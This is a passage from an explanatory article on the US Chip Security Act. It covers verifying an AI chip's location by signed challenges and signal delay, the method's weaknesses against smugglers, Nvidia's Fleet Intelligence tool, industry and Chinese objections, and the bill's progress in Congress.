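Before the bill was introduced, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored it, told Reuters that he also planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft that Congress took up left this out. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft barred features that could disable a chip without due process and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a study.

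### How signal delay limits distance

A chip does not need a satellite receiver to give useful evidence of its location. It needs a secret key that nobody can easily copy and a connection to a computer whose location is known. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had such keys since the H100, to let customers confirm that they are dealing with a genuine chip. Foster proposed using existing features of this kind, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). A check would work like this:

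1. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms that the signature could only have come from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates how far away the chip could be.

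No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the calculation uses half the time:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km from Singapore. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, or 200 km a millisecond, so a chip that replied over fibre would be within 1,000 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply in less than 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 = 17.3 milliseconds, however good its connection.

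The table gives the shortest possible reply times to a server in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Chip's location | Distance | At the speed of light | Through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 10 ms | 14 ms |
| Hanoi | 2,200 km | 15 ms | 22 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,470 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

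Real replies take longer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Using the full speed of light is still safer when ruling out a location, because a rich smuggler could use microwave links that are faster than fibre, as some financial traders already do.

The method makes it hard to pass off a distant chip as a nearby one. A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen answer as fast as one in Kuala Lumpur. Sending the traffic through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it, and the signature has to travel back.

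Tim Fist, a former engineer, said the method could identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That is realistic for Malaysia or Singapore, which are far from China, but it would be much harder for northern Vietnam. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond to prove that a chip had not crossed the border.

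### What it would have shown about the dummy servers

Prosecutors say Super Micro's servers were already in China when auditors visited Company-1 in August 2025 and found replicas. The replicas could not have passed a location check, because they did not work and so could not have signed a challenge. Moving a serial-number sticker from a real server to a fake one does not move the key inside the chip. The real servers would have replied too slowly to be in Malaysia or Singapore, or not replied at all.

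Company-1 could have explained the missing replies by claiming that the servers were still in their boxes. New equipment often waits weeks for power and cooling, and some of the replicas were in boxes. The check would therefore need a deadline for the first reply. If Company-1 had been given 60 days to get its servers online, for example, those sent to China in April and May would have been overdue by July, before the audit and about five months before the Commerce Department's visit.

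By then, $510 million worth of servers would already have been gone. But Company-1 bought servers for two years, so an early warning could have prevented many later sales if the next order had been refused. The warning would also have had to reach someone outside the scheme, since two of the people accused of arranging the orders were managers at Super Micro.

Regular checks would also work against the method DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly used, which was to install chips in a lawful data centre and dismantle it after the inspection. The chips would pass the first checks and then stop responding, which would give investigators a date and a last known location.

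### Where the method fails

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but investigators can conclude very little from a slow one. A chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network might take 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, which is also long enough for a reply from Shenzhen. Investigators can reduce this problem by repeating the test and using the fastest result, or by placing more servers near the data centres. Each extra millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds up to 150 km to the maximum distance.

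Some lawful customers keep their chips off the internet for security. Those chips could not respond to a remote server, so someone would have to inspect the sites in person. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, cites the bill's option for on-site audits as the solution. But a smuggler could also claim to run an isolated data centre. BIS would need to limit this exception to customers it had good reason to trust, or it would soon be relying on physical inspections again.

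The check depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Chipmakers design the hardware to resist extraction, but smugglers would have physical possession of the chips, plenty of time and a strong financial motive. Extracting one key would let them hide the location of only one chip, but a design flaw that exposed every key would be far worse, because BIS would then receive convincing false evidence that smuggled chips were where they should be.

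The bill would have the least effect on chips that have already left the country. Companies could add location software to some older models with an update, but the A100 came out before Nvidia built in the necessary key, and nobody can force smugglers to install an update. Many of the chips already smuggled to China will remain useful for years.

Checking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. ByteDance's rented B200s in Malaysia would pass every location test, so the Chip Security Act cannot replace controls on remote access.

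### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. According to news reports at the time, installation was optional, and the software estimated a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

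A voluntary tool can help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool is free. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

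The new requirement should make it harder for a company like Megaspeed to hide missing chips. But it does not appear to cover front companies in the United States, such as Janford Realtor, or buyers that are not cloud companies. Nvidia may also have less influence over customers who buy from server makers, as Company-1 did.

Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November and since returned as chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had previously dismissed reports of smuggling through phantom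 data centres as far-fetched.

Nvidia has not published results showing how often the software places a chip in the right country, or how well it works when a customer tries to deceive it. AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs already in data centres. If so, Nvidia has tried it on a large scale, though on fewer chips than smugglers are thought to have taken to China.

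There is other encouraging evidence that the method can work, but it is limited. The Center for AI Safety says that working prototypes exist on H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips. But Alphabet runs the data centres and wants the tracking to succeed, so its experience doesn't show whether a smuggler could defeat it. A better test would be to give some chips to a team of experts, let them move the chips abroad and see whether they could fake the replies.

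### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, said that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

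Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location software, so it is hard to argue that checking a chip's location is infeasible. The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer, because getting it to work on cooperative customers' chips is much easier than catching a smuggler. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Center for AI Safety called this a Catch-22, since nobody can test something at that scale without deploying it. The Commerce Department could avoid the problem by starting with one country, such as Malaysia, and expanding the requirement if the error rate was low.

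Critics also worry that a tracking feature would give hackers a new way in. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs random numbers reveals its identity and rough location, and it need not accept any other commands. Software that collects detailed information from thousands of servers is a bigger target. CSIS notes that the draft bill required Commerce to make sure the mechanisms did not create exploitable weaknesses, though CSIS qualified this with "in theory". Another risk comes from a provision for an optional government register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which Rehman would like to make compulsory. The register would help investigators, but foreign spies would also want it.

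The industry fears that foreign customers will not want American chips that report to American servers. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, according to an NBC News report relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The companies would profit from the bill, so their forecast deserves some scepticism. Still, their argument became stronger in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for many sales to Southeast Asia. A Malaysian company that can prove where its chips are has a better case for a licence, and Huawei cannot yet supply enough chips to be a serious alternative for most buyers.

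### China's questions about back doors

On 31 July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in its H20 chips. A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

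Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. He rejected comparisons with the feature that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can turn it off.

The regulator had some reason to suspect a back door in the H20, since members of Congress were openly proposing to track exported chips and Foster had talked about stopping some of those chips from starting up. But it did not publish evidence of one, and it had another reason to discourage sales, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

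Location verification is not a back door in the usual sense if customers know about it and it cannot control the chip. But Reber's distinction has become harder for Nvidia to rely on. Fleet Intelligence is still visible and separate from the hardware, which is a real difference, but it began as optional software and many customers now have to run it to keep buying chips.

Beijing's objections to tracking matter less for the smuggling problem than those of customers in Malaysia or the Gulf. The export rules bar the most powerful chips from China, so a Chinese company that avoids them because it fears tracking is doing what the controls intend.

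### Progress in Congress

Supporters tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for their version.

Huang resigned that month over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, and his resignation helped the bill. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). At the December hearing, Tim Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted without "perpetual oversight". Political Wire reported that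 he endorsed a group of chip bills that day. The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, which had not become law by early December.

Foster intends to go further and introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a kill switch, which Alperovitch said the current bill does not contain, and would give foreign customers a better reason to worry.
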